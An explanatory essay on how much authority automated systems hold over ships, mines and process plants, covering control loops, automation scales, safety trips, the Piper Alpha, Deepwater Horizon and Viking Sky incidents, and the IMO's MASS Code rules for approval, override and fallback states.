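# How much authority AI systems should hold over ships, mines and industrial plants

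## What does it mean for a machine to hold authority over a ship, a mine or a plant?

Software now steers ships, drives haul trucks in mines and adjusts valves in refineries and chemical plants. An *embedded agent* is software that senses a physical operation, chooses actions and carries them out through equipment such as rudders, brakes or valves. Its *authority* is its permission to carry out a given kind of action, under stated conditions, without a person approving it first. Machines have long held this kind of authority. A thermostat, for example, lights a boiler without anyone's approval. Newer agents choose among more actions, with larger effects, in situations their designers could not list beforehand, which makes it harder to decide what to permit.

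Software might navigate a container ship along a busy coast at night, with one officer on watch. Four decisions come up before dawn. The swell pushes the bow two degrees off its heading, and the rudder needs a small correction. A tanker crosses from starboard, and the ship has to give way. A new forecast makes a longer route look safer than the planned one. Then the oil pressure in the main engine drops, and the engine will be wrecked if it keeps running.

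Nobody approves the rudder correction, even on an ordinary ship, because the autopilot makes it. Who approves the other three actions is less settled. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code, which is voluntary for now. Under the code, only the master, the person in command of the ship, may approve the voyage plan, but software may make the turn for the tanker (IMO, 2026). The chapter on machinery names nobody who must approve an engine shutdown.

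### Loops and layers

All four decisions reach the ship through control loops. A sensor measures something, in this case a gyrocompass measuring the heading. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the *setpoint*, and works out a correction. An actuator applies the correction: the steering gear moves the rudder, the heading changes, and the compass measures it again. The simplest rule for the controller is

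rudder angle = K × (set heading − measured heading)

where K is a number that an engineer picks for the ship. With K at 1.5, a ship two degrees off its heading gets three degrees of rudder. Real autopilots add a term for how fast the ship is already turning, so that it does not swing past the mark.

Control loops nest inside one another. The software that avoids the tanker changes the heading setpoint, and the autopilot moves the rudder to match. The voyage plan supplies the headings for the whole passage. The same steering gear therefore moves for all three reasons, and someone watching only the rudder could not tell a routine correction from the first seconds of a diversion. Stopping the engine is different because it takes an actuator away from every loop that relies on it. It also weakens the steering, because a rudder works poorly once the propeller stops pushing water past it.

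Industrial sites stack their loops in a similar way, usually described using the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with US and foreign partner agencies, lays out this model. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. In the model, level 0 contains the field devices, which are the sensors and actuators that touch the process. Level 1 contains local controllers, which regulate one machine or line. Level 2 supervises that line and gives its operators their screens, and level 3 supervises the whole site and keeps its production history. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

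An agent's place in this stack largely determines how far its mistakes spread. A faulty controller at level 1 opens one wrong valve, but a faulty optimiser at level 3 can send a wrong setpoint to fifty controllers, which then carry it out correctly. In a mine, the computer on a truck brakes for a fallen rock, while the dispatch system assigns trucks to shovels and can send every truck down the same bad road. According to CISA, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. A language model on the business network has no route to a valve until somebody builds one. That route could be something other than a control system, such as a maintenance schedule that fitters follow without question.

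### Capability, authority and responsibility

Capability is what an agent can do, authority is what it is allowed to do, and responsibility is having to answer for the result. In voyage planning, software can have the capability while the ship's master keeps the authority and the responsibility. IMO foresees navigation systems that can draw up a complete voyage plan by themselves, but bars them from using it until the master approves. It also requires a human master to be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation.

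The opposite mismatch, authority without capability, is more dangerous. Software that avoids collisions well in clear weather may still have permission to act when fog blocks its cameras, unless something withdraws that permission. The IMO therefore asks that each autonomous system be able to detect whether it is still within its *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended.

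IMO defines an agent as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". "Responsible" here can only mean that the agent has the job, since a person must still answer for the ship. Under this definition, a ship's papers can list an officer or a program in the same column, and the supervisor can also be a program. For example, the code allows either an independent function or a human operator to supervise the system that watches the ship's stability. A document that lists a function as supervised therefore does not establish that a person is watching it.

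### The parts of a grant

An inspector can test a grant of authority only if it specifies the action, the conditions under which the grant holds, and how large an effect the agent may cause and for how long. It must also say who is told of the action, who can veto it and who can undo it. A grant such as "the software may avoid collisions" is too vague to check. Here is one plausible set of grants for the four decisions of the night, with invented figures.

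| | Trim the rudder | Turn for the tanker | Change the voyage plan | Shut down the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Up to 5° of rudder either way | Up to 40° to starboard | New route, same port | Stop the main engine |
| Conditions | Compass healthy | Visibility above 2 miles, light traffic | Master's approval | Oil pressure below a set limit |
| Size and duration | A degree or two, for seconds | A mile off track, for 20 minutes | Many miles, for a day or more | No propulsion until restart |
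| Who learns of it | Nobody, unless they read the log | Officer, at once | Master, beforehand | Officer and master, at once |
| Who can veto | Nobody, in practice | Officer, within one minute | Master | Officer, in narrow waters only |
| Who can undo | Autopilot, at the next correction | Officer, once the tanker is clear | Master, minus the fuel spent | Engineer, after finding the fault |

The duration of an error is easy to overlook. A one-degree heading error barely matters over ten seconds, but over an hour at 15 knots it puts the ship about a quarter of a nautical mile off its track. Similarly, a change to a plant's setpoint that is too small to set off any alarm can do damage over weeks.

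The conditions can be concrete. In its template for describing how a ship will operate, IMO suggests limits on wind, sea state, visibility and even the number of other ships within six nautical miles. Conditions can also change the rest of the grant. Far out at sea, stopping a failing engine means some hours of drifting, so there is little reason to wait for a person. In a narrow channel, the same shutdown could put the ship aground, and an officer might well prefer to keep steering and ruin the engine. That is why the table above gives the officer a veto only in narrow waters.

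A person can nearly always reverse a command, for example by closing a valve, restarting an engine or turning a ship back, but may not be able to reverse its effects. Closing the valve does not recover gas that has already escaped, and restarting the engine does not free a ship that has run aground. *Override* means taking over control of a function that software or a remote operator is running, and it guarantees only that someone can change the next command.

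### Scales of automation

Engineers have tried for decades to put a number on all this. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people and computers might share the control of undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. In the wording that later became standard, its ten levels are roughly these:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
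2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

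Authority, in the sense of acting without prior approval, begins between levels 5 and 6. The scale is not consistent in what it measures, since the lower levels describe who chooses, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether the person is told afterwards. It also assumes that the person loses whatever control the computer gains. That is doubtful even for a simple autopilot. An officer probably has more command of the ship when using an autopilot with tight limits and an off switch within reach than when steering by hand for four hours. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

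Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. When a ship meets a tanker, for example, radar and cameras may detect the tanker without human help, and software may compute how close it will pass. The officer may still choose the turn, which the autopilot then executes alone. They also warned that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The officer who used to plot the tanker's track now has to judge whether a computer has plotted it correctly, which takes a different skill.

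IMO has built nearly the same four functions into the MASS Code, where a "control action" can be the acquisition of information, its analysis, decision-making or the implementation of actions. IMO's earlier scoping work, which tested existing shipping treaties against the new technology, used a much coarser scheme that sorted whole ships into four degrees: a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship with none, and a fully autonomous ship. These degrees are a reasonable way to find out which treaty clauses assume a crew, but they mostly record where the people are and give little information about who decides what.

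The container ship shows why a single level is a poor description of a machine's authority over a whole ship. In the table, the rudder correction is at level 8 on the ten-level ladder, the turn for the tanker at 6, the voyage plan at 5 and the engine shutdown, in open water, at 7. The average is 6.5, which describes none of them. A regulator who approved "a level 6 ship" would have given the machine too much authority over the voyage plan and required a pointless veto over every rudder correction. The levels can also change during a voyage, since the engine shutdown drops to level 6 when the ship enters a channel.

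The record that accompanies a ship's certificate under the MASS Code has a separate entry for each combination of voyage phase, function and mode of operation, instead of a single number. For each entry, IMO asks who performs the function, who supervises it, and where each of them is. The blank form has room for two phases, three functions and three modes, which makes eighteen lines, and a real ship would need more.

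A remote operator ashore can also hold very different amounts of control from the same workstation. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) takes four modes from an international vocabulary standard for autonomous ships. Under strategic control, the operator instructs a whole fleet, for instance on saving fuel. Under tactical control, the operator influences the decisions of one ship's automation, such as its route or speed, while the automation continues to steer. Under direct control, the operator replaces the automation's decisions, and under monitoring, the operator watches for anything abnormal. In the paper's example of a ship entering a difficult harbour, the operator may go from tactical to direct control within a single approach, and "remotely controlled" could describe either mode.

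### Approval, veto and review

People can check a machine's decisions at three points. With *sign-off*, a person approves a specific action before the machine carries it out. With *supervision with a veto*, the machine proceeds unless someone stops it. With *review*, someone reads the record afterwards and decides whether the machine should keep its authority. Engineers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

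Sign-off and veto differ in what the system does when the officer doesn't respond. If the officer has dozed off, a system that needs sign-off does nothing, while a system subject to a veto goes ahead. Neither default is safe in every case. Doing nothing is the better default for a change of voyage plan, because the old plan still stands. But if a tanker is closing and the system needs approval to act, an unanswered request could lead to a collision.

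In some cases, the time available determines whether a person can hold authority over a decision. An autopilot that corrects the rudder every two seconds makes 7,200 corrections in a four-hour watch, and no officer could meaningfully approve each one. If a tanker is six nautical miles away and closing at 24 knots, the officer has fifteen minutes, which is ample time to approve the software's response if the officer is awake and the software gives an early alert. If the alert comes with one minute to go, the officer formally still has a veto but has very little chance to use it well.

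Review comes too late to change the decision under review, but it can reveal patterns that no single decision shows, such as software that turned safely for eleven tankers in a row but turned late every time. It depends entirely on the log, and IMO asks for at least 30 days of data, detailed enough to reconstruct both automated and human decisions. Review alone is a weak safeguard for irreversible actions, because the first bad case may also be the worst.

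The three forms also combine within one decision. When the master approves a voyage plan, the software makes every turn in it, within set limits of deviation, without further approval. One signature can therefore hand over several hundred later actions. Whether the master has really approved them depends on how closely anyone read the plan and how well conditions that night match its assumptions.

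## Why do safety systems already act without asking anyone?

An automatic protective shutdown, which engineers call a *trip*, happens without anyone approving it at the time. The engineer who sets the limit for a trip has to look much further ahead than a master who signs a voyage plan, because the trip may happen twenty years later. Refineries, power stations and ships' engine rooms have relied on trips for decades, with little argument about whether machines should have that power, so trips are a good example for studying what the case for machine authority depends on.

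### From sensor to closed valve

In a process plant, trips usually belong to a *safety instrumented system*, a separate system of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. Suppose a vessel takes in gas from a pipeline and normally runs at 40 bar, with a trip limit of 50. Three sensors measure the pressure. A small dedicated computer, the logic solver, compares each reading with the limit. When any two of the three are above it, the logic solver cuts the current to a solenoid valve, which has been feeding compressed air to a much larger valve on the inlet pipe. The air escapes, a spring drives the large valve shut, and gas stops entering the vessel. The sequence takes perhaps ten seconds, most of which the large valve spends closing. The valve then stays shut, even if the pressure falls, until someone resets it.

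With this voting, a sensor that fails high cannot shut the plant down by itself, and a sensor stuck at 40 bar cannot prevent a shutdown, because the other two outvote it. If the plant had only two sensors and either could trigger a shutdown, it would catch nearly every real danger but have about twice as many false shutdowns as with one sensor.

Electric current and air pressure hold the inlet valve open, so a power cut, a broken wire or a burst air hose also closes it. The designers have in effect decided that the gas should stop whenever there is doubt.

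The trip is separate from the ordinary controller, which also measures the pressure, because the controller is often what has failed. If both systems shared a sensor and it stuck at 38 bar, the controller would open the inlet further to bring the pressure back up, and the trip would not detect the rise. Separation also lets engineers retune the controller, or replace it with one that learned its behaviour from data, without changing the trip. US rules for ships follow the same logic. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vital System Automation* requires a primary control system, a manual alternative and, for specified machinery, a safety control system. It defines equipment as independent if it does its job regardless of what else fails.

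A *safety integrity level* grades how reliably such a function works. For functions that rarely have to act, the international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 measure this as the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when the plant needs it.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
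| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The faults that matter here are dangerous and undetected, such as a valve that has seized open and gives no sign of it until someone tests it. If these faults arise at a rate λ per hour, the chance that one is present t hours after the last test is roughly λt. That chance climbs from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, where T is the interval between tests, so its average is

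probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

If λ is 0.000001 per hour and the trip is tested every year (8,760 hours), the probability that it fails when needed is about 0.0044, which is level 2. If the pressure would otherwise burst the vessel once in ten years, the trip should fail to prevent it about once in 2,300 years.

Testing twice as often halves the figure to 0.0022, which is still level 2. Adding a second inlet valve in series lowers it much further. If the two valves failed independently, the chance of finding both stuck would be about (λT)²/3, or 0.000026, which is level 4. But the same dirty gas can jam both. If 5% of the faults affect the two valves together, those shared faults alone contribute 0.0002, and the pair ends up at level 3. The arithmetic covers only random hardware faults, not a limit that someone set at the wrong value or a trip that a maintenance crew bypassed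 and forgot to restore.

People are much less reliable by the same measure. When engineers add up a plant's protective layers, they commonly assume that a trained operator with a clear alarm and at least ten minutes to respond will fail about one time in ten, more than twenty times as often as the single valve in the example.

### The time a person needs

Reliability is a matter of degree, and a plant might accept a less reliable human for the sake of better judgement. Time sets a harder limit. Sign-off is possible only if

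time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time left before harm

The *process safety time* is the time between an initial failure and the resulting harm if no protection acts. Suppose a failed controller lets the pressure in the gas vessel rise by half a bar per second, and the vessel may rupture at 75 bar. The process safety time is then 70 seconds. An alarm at 45 bar sounds after 10 seconds, and the valve needs 10 to close, so the operator has 50 seconds to look at the right screen, work out that the reading is real, choose to shut down and reach the button. Some operators would manage that in good conditions. The trip fires at 20 seconds and has the valve shut by 30, which is 40 seconds before the vessel may rupture.

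Nuclear regulators' rules allow for the time operators need to understand an accident. In Britain and Germany, reactors are usually designed so that their protection works without human help for about the first thirty minutes. Operators may act sooner, and often will, but the safety analysis doesn't rely on it. Most of the half hour is for working out what has happened, since pressing a button takes far less time. Working out what has happened is also the part that varies most in experiments on how quickly people take over from automation.

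The time argument can show that a person is too slow to approve an action, but not that a machine will choose the action well. Trips can be relied on to choose well because they check only a narrow condition, such as whether the pressure is above 50 bar. Someone who wants to let software act without approval on its interpretation of a camera image needs a separate argument that the interpretation is reliable, however little time there is.

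Enough time does not guarantee that people will use it, either. In the North Sea in 1988, they had about twenty minutes.

On the evening of 6 July, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its relief valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded at about ten o'clock. The platform had diesel pumps for drenching fires with seawater, but the crew had switched them to manual start because the water intakes can suck in a diver. According to Oil & Gas Journal (1990), summarising the public inquiry under Lord Cullen, only Piper Alpha kept its pumps on manual during diving, and it continued to do so despite a recommendation to change. The explosion damaged the manual controls, and nobody managed to start the pumps. Even on automatic, they might not have saved the platform, because scale would have blocked many of the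 nozzles.

Two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore, fed into the same pipeline network. Their crews could see the fire but kept pumping. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, they did not feel they had the authority to stop production without instructions from shore. At 10.20 pm the gas pipe from Tartan failed and began to feed the fire with up to 33 tons of gas per second. The disaster killed 167 men in all.

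*Process Safety*, a retrospective from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the gas already inside three high-pressure pipelines, and closing a valve on Tartan would not have emptied them. But continued production could sustain the fire that was heating those pipes, as BTW Media points out, and an earlier shutdown might have given the men on Piper more time. Piper's manager could not order one, because authority to shut down did not extend from one platform to another, even though the pipes connected them.

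Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had more automation but still left the decisive steps to people. On 20 April 2010, gas from the well reached the rig and set off detectors on the bridge. The general alarm had been set so that a person had to sound it. The rig's chief electronics technician later testified that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. The crew also had to decide whether to stop the engines, which were a likely source of ignition but kept the rig in position above the well. The first explosion came at about 9.49 pm. Some seven minutes later, a supervisor pressed the button for the emergency disconnect, which should have sealed the well and released the rig from it. The rig did not come free, probably because the explosions had already damaged the cables or hydraulic lines. Eleven people died. A separate automatic system, meant to close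 the well after a loss of power, communications and hydraulic pressure, also failed to seal it, so the accident is poor evidence that automation would have been enough. It is better evidence that an emergency command has to go out while the equipment that carries it still works.

### Authority to stop and authority to carry on

On Tartan and Claymore, stopping required approval but carrying on did not. Most safety engineering does the reverse. Under the US ship rules, equipment that trips automatically must be reset manually before it can run again, so an automatic system may stop an engine but a person has to decide that the trouble is over. The European Union's *Directive 2009/45/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) takes the same approach to watertight doors on passenger ships. It provides for closing them remotely but forbids any arrangement that would open one remotely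 from the central control position. Somebody has to go to the door, where they can see whether there is water behind it or a person in the way.

A system can have wide authority to stop equipment and very little to start it when the stopped state is safe and well understood. A closed valve is much the same regardless of who closed it or why. But starting a pump is safe only if all its parts are in place, and the night shift on Piper Alpha could not tell from the control panel that a valve was missing.

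Authority to continue is easier to forget because nobody exercises it at any particular moment. Railways address this with the dead man's handle, which stops the train unless the driver keeps holding it. A pipeline platform could work on the same principle, closing its export valve unless it keeps receiving a signal that the neighbouring platform is operating safely. That would have taken the decision whether to continue away from the crews on Tartan and Claymore and their managers ashore. It would also have shut down three platforms whenever a radio link failed, and an operator might well have switched it off after repeated shutdowns.

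All of this assumes that the stopped state is safe. For a ship, it may be the most dangerous state there is.

### The engines of the *Viking Sky*

On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was carrying 1,374 people across Hustadvika, an exposed and rocky stretch of the Norwegian coast, in a storm. Four diesel generators powered its propellers and steering. One was out of service, and the other three shut down automatically. The fullest account is the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024).

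Each engine had a trip that stopped it when lubricating oil pressure was low, to protect it from damage. A four-second delay kept brief dips from setting off the trip. The oil tanks under at least the two engines that stopped first were less than half as full as when the shipyard delivered the ship, and as the ship rolled, the suction pipes drew in air. The pressure fell, and at 1.45 pm the trips stopped two engines, as their designers intended. The ship slowed, and below six knots its stabilising fins retracted automatically. Each automatic system was reasonable by itself, but the second worsened the rolling that had set off the first. The crew restarted one engine at 1.56 and put the fins back out. Less than three minutes later, the ship lost all main power.

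By the inequality above, the crew had had enough time before that, with hours to do a job that takes minutes, but they never got past noticing the problem. Low-level alarms for one of the oil tanks had gone off at 5.02 that morning, at 7.04 and twice at 9.04. The engineers on watch acknowledged them and did nothing more. According to NSIA, the crew had lost faith in the unreliable level sensors, and had lowered the alarm limits over the years, probably to reduce the number of alarms. The control room got about 150 alarms in one four-hour watch, from a system that also reported open refrigerator doors. At 1.17 pm, an officer logged the heavy-weather checklist as complete, including an item on oil levels, although no one had added any oil. When a low-pressure alarm sounded at 1.37, the engineer acknowledged that too.

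About 1,000 alarms went off in the ten seconds after the blackout. The engineers did not know why the engines had stopped, and took 14 minutes to start refilling the tanks. The trips then delayed the restart, because an engine would not start under remote control until someone had reset the alarm at the engine and again in the control room. Several attempts failed because the steps were done in the wrong order. The ship's automatic blackout recovery relied on a standby generator, but none was available, and the crew had never practised recovering without one. Both anchors dragged. At 2.27 the ship, which had a draught of about 6.5 metres, drifted over a rock charted at ten metres in waves of several metres. Both propulsion motors were working by 2.37, 39 minutes after the blackout. The ship was within its own length of running aground. If the motors had not restarted, it would have struck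 before the first helicopter or tug arrived.

The chief engineer then ran the motors by hand for a while so that they would not trip each time a propeller came out of the water. An electrician stood by to reset them as fast as possible when the automatic protection did trip them.

The trips left the ship without power for 39 minutes, but they quite possibly saved the engines needed to restore it. The engine manufacturer told NSIA that even a short intake of air can lead to severe engine damage. If an officer had blocked the trips and the engines had run on without oil, they might have seized, and the crew could not then have restarted them at 2.22, with rocks on every side. NSIA blamed the low oil levels, the design of the tanks and the alarm system, and did not treat the trips as the fault. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* accepts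 the oil as the cause but rejects some of NSIA's other conclusions.

### When is stopping worth it?

The choice comes down to comparing a false trip with a missed one. Let p be the probability, given what the sensors show, that the danger is real. Stopping costs S whether or not it is. Running on costs nothing if the alarm is false and E if it is true. The expected cost of a false trip is (1 − p)S, and the expected extra cost of a missed one is p(E − S). The second is larger, and stopping is the better choice, whenever

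p > S / E

The figures here are invented but plausible. A gas plant might lose £500,000 by stopping and £500 million in an explosion, so it should trip on a 0.1% chance that the danger is real, and nearly all its trips will look like mistakes afterwards. For a ship far out at sea, stopping might cost £20,000 in lost time and running on might wreck a £2 million engine, so the threshold is 1%. In a narrow channel, a stopped ship might have a one in twenty chance of a £200 million grounding, so the expected loss from stopping is £10 million, which is more than the engine is worth. Even certainty that the oil pressure was too low would not justify stopping there, provided that the engine would last until the ship was clear.

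The result depends mostly on that proviso. If the engine will fail within a minute anyway, a ship that keeps it running loses the engine and still runs aground, so E rises to £12 million and the threshold falls to 83%. Stopping looks better still if a rested engine can restart and a seized one cannot. The right decision therefore depends on how long a damaged engine will keep turning and how far away the rocks are, neither of which an oil-pressure switch measures.

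Money is also a poor measure when the ship carries passengers, although counting them would usually raise S and E together near a coast.

### Warnings and overrides at sea

The main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), splits the decision to shut down machinery between the machine and the officer. It requires automatic shutoff for failures, such as a loss of lubricating oil, that could quickly lead to complete breakdown, serious damage or explosion, though a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, may permit an override. For automated propulsion, the treaty requires a warning to the officer on watch before a slowdown or shutdown, early enough to assess the ship's situation. The officer must also have a chance to intervene by hand, unless intervening would destroy the engine or propulsion equipment within a short time, for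 example during overspeed, when an engine races out of control.

Justice Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces* sets Canada's rules for engine rooms that are unattended for part of the day. It makes propulsion an exception to the general duty to shut down dangerous machinery automatically. Propulsion may stop automatically only where serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion could otherwise follow. Any override must be impossible to activate by accident, and a visible sign must show when it is active, so that an override switched on in a storm isn't left on long afterwards.

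The US rules go further and forbid an automatic trip that would leave the ship without propulsion if a safety limit control offers a safe alternative. A limit control keeps a machine running within a set range, for instance by reducing its power. The same rules list the preferred state for each kind of equipment after a failure. A burner valve should close, but if the propulsion trip itself fails, the engine should stay as it is and an alarm should sound. The designers of the gas vessel chose the opposite for their inlet valve, and both choices are sensible.

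Many older ships now run with a cap on engine power to cut their carbon emissions, not to protect the engine. IMO rules let the crew exceed the cap to keep the ship safe or to save life, for example in bad weather or a rescue. ICS, IMPA and IHMA, which represent shipowners, pilots and harbour masters, stress in *Addressing the emerging risks associated with the use of shaft or engine* (2024) that the master and the officer on watch must be free to use their own judgement about when to exceed the cap. This override is easier to grant than one on the oil-pressure trip, because using it does not risk seizing the engine.

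An officer who can block a shutdown still needs to know what blocking it will do. The officer can see the rocks from the bridge but needs the engineer below to report the oil pressure. On the *Viking Sky*, the bridge team asked the control room immediately after the blackout how long the ship would be without propulsion, and the engineers could not tell them.

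## What may an autonomous ship decide for itself under the international code?

The MASS Code provides for cargo ships with a master in an office ashore, an empty engine room and software that decides the turns. On the *Viking Sky*, by contrast, the officers who could see the rocks and the engineers who could read the oil pressure were on the same ship. How much a ship under the Code may decide for itself varies by function, and in several places depends on terms that IMO has not defined.

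### A voluntary code, for now

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. The code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, which in practice means most cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It does not cover passenger ships, including cruise ships like the *Viking Sky*. Nearly every provision is worded as a recommendation, with "should" where a treaty would use "shall", but SOLAS and the international collision regulations (COLREG) still bind the ships the code covers.

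The code applies to a ship only if the technology supports or replaces work that people on board would otherwise do, and the flag state's government, the *flag administration*, judges the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It then applies to individual functions. A container ship with a full crew could come under the code for its collision-avoidance software alone, while engineers run the engine room under the ordinary rules.

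The chapter on the "human element" took longest to write. An earlier timetable had scheduled the code for adoption in 2025, according to IACS (2026), the association of classification societies, which survey and certify ships. By the middle of that year, MarineLink reported, the committee had finished 18 chapters, and the human element chapter was the main one still open. Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) had offered a new draft of it, with support from the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and international bodies for shipmasters and transport workers.

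A binding version is supposed to follow. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on it will start in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Before then, governments are to gather evidence on how the voluntary code works, during an *experience-building phase*. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) says the working group ran out of time in May to discuss how to run this phase. The committee left its framework, reporting template and data repository to the December 2026 session. Several delegations called the dates for the binding code unrealistic and suggested that it enter into force in 2036. The committee kept 2032 but may revisit the date.

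### From a blinded camera to a dragging anchor

IMO distinguishes the limits of each system from those of the ship, because a ship can lose one of its systems and still sail safely. Each autonomous function has its own operational design domain, and the ship has an *operational envelope*, the documented capabilities and limits within which it may operate autonomously or remotely.

Suppose fog prevents the container ship's cameras from picking out small boats. The camera system has left its operational design domain, but the ship is still within its envelope if the radar can cover the gap, perhaps at a lower speed. IMO calls this a *degraded state* and counts it as part of normal operation. If the radar then fails, the ship can no longer detect a fishing boat ahead, so it has left its envelope and should enter a *fallback state*, a predefined state such as holding position or lying at anchor.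 If that fails as well, for instance because the anchor drags, a contingency plan takes effect, perhaps with a call for a tug. If failures take a ship out of its envelope and it doesn't reach any fallback state, it is in what IMO calls an *unsafe state*.

The designer chooses the ship's fallback states, and IMO does not list acceptable ones. The ship's record must give the entry conditions and response for each state and, if there are several, the order in which to try them. Each response must be testable. The ship should alert people when it enters a fallback state, or when it needs to enter one but cannot.

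All this relies on the ship detecting that it has crossed a limit. That is easy for wind speed but much harder for vision, because a camera frozen on an image of an empty sea keeps showing one whatever is ahead. IMO does not specify how often a system may be wrong about whether it is within its domain.

A fallback state is supposed to be simple, but the ship must still avoid harming others while in it. A ship holding position in a shipping lane needs most of its collision avoidance, which may be the function that has just failed. IMO therefore wants more than one independent fallback state available at any time where the risk assessment shows a need for it. Independence is hard to achieve at sea because holding position with thrusters and steaming slowly into the wind both need engine power. Anchoring needs much less, but it only works where the water is shallow enough and the seabed holds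 the anchor, and both of the *Viking Sky*'s anchors dragged.

A fallback state should not create an "intolerable risk", which the IMO defines as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable. That definition is circular, so the shipowner and the flag administration in effect set the threshold when they agree on the risk assessment.

### Different authority for different functions

| Function | What software may do without approval | Where a person comes in |
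|---|---|---|
| Voyage plan | Draft a plan, check it, propose changes | Master approves the plan and every change |
| Following the route | Steer within preset limits of deviation | Master gets an alert if conditions call for a deviation |
| Avoiding collisions | Choose a manoeuvre and carry it out | No approval required, but a person can override |
| Stability | Measure, warn, suggest a remedy | Code names nobody to carry it out |
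| Anchoring | Drop the anchor in a fallback state or emergency | Remote operators, if involved, need enough information and control |
| Machinery | Keep power available, including from backups | No automatic or remote start while someone works on it |
| Fire | Detect a fire, locate it, raise the alarm | Control stations can operate each system, but code names nobody to decide |

The rule on the voyage plan is the strictest of these. IMO says use of an unapproved plan "should not be possible", so the software must block it, and an instruction to the crew is not enough. As part of approving the plan, the master must also check that it is correct.

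The code implies that collision-avoidance software may act without human approval, but does not say so expressly. IMO defines "autonomous" as able to determine control actions without human intervention, lists collision avoidance among the functions that may be autonomous, and sets no approval requirement for it. However, the people responsible for the ship must be able to "verify system-initiated decisions, as appropriate", and a cautious flag administration could take that to mean that an officer must confirm each turn in a busy strait.

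The *stability control system* works out whether the ship is at risk of capsizing or rolling too heavily. It may suggest a remedy, such as a new speed or course, but it does not carry it out. This limit makes sense, because pumping ballast water to the wrong side can make a list worse. However, IMO also wants the system to send its data to other "relevant systems". If the navigation software receives the suggestion and acts on it, the remedy is carried out without a person's approval. A flag administration that wants a person to review the suggestion first has to request this.

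The code restricts automatic operation when people are near machinery. A drifting ship needs a generator that starts by itself after a blackout, but that generator can kill a technician who has a hand inside it. IMO therefore asks for measures that prevent automatic and remote starts during servicing and allow a safe restart afterwards. The night shift on Piper Alpha needed a similar safeguard for its pump. Some extinguishing gases can suffocate people, so the fire rules require a warning on board before and during release, and a way to isolate the system before anyone enters the compartment.

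All the limits in the table come from Part III of the code, which sets goals for particular functions. A flag administration may agree to waive whole chapters of Part III, depending on how the ship will operate and which functions it has. The wording allows more than the obvious use, which is to exempt a ship from a chapter on something it doesn't do. Part II, which makes a human master responsible for the ship, applies in every case.

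### One turn for one tanker

Software is steering the container ship north at 15 knots, with an officer on watch. The tanker is again six nautical miles away and closing at 24 knots, this time about 33 degrees off the starboard bow. Its bearing is not changing, so the ships will collide unless one of them changes course or speed.

Under the IMO code, the navigation system should monitor its surroundings continuously and predict how the situation will develop. Under COLREG, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and should avoid crossing ahead if it can. Its turn must be early, and large enough for the other ship to notice. The IMO code also requires that the software should assess the risk first, stay within safe operating limits and not steer out of one danger into another.

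How early is early enough depends on geometry. Until somebody turns, the tanker approaches along a straight line towards the container ship. A turn of 40 degrees to starboard bends the tanker's path, as seen from the container ship, away from that line by an angle φ. The ships then pass at

miss distance = R × sin φ

where R is the distance between them at the moment of the turn. If the tanker is making 14 knots, φ is about 21 degrees and sin φ is about 0.36. Turning at once, at six miles, gives a miss of 2.1 miles. To pass one mile clear, the ship has to turn while the tanker is still 2.8 miles away, which is eight minutes after it first appeared. The officer's real deadline is earlier than that, because a large ship takes a minute or more to swing round.

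If the software waits until 2.8 miles, the ship will be about 0.9 miles off its planned track when the tanker passes. If the preset limit of deviation is half a mile, the ship will cross it about three minutes into the turn, and the master should get an alert. But IMO also bars the software from modifying the voyage plan without the master's approval. If this detour counts as a modification, the software must break either the approval rule or the collision regulations. The sensible reading is that a temporary detour is not a new plan, so the alert is enough. An owner could remove the doubt by setting limits wide enough for any likely turn, or by exempting collision avoidance from them in the *concept of operations*, the document that describes how the ship will work.

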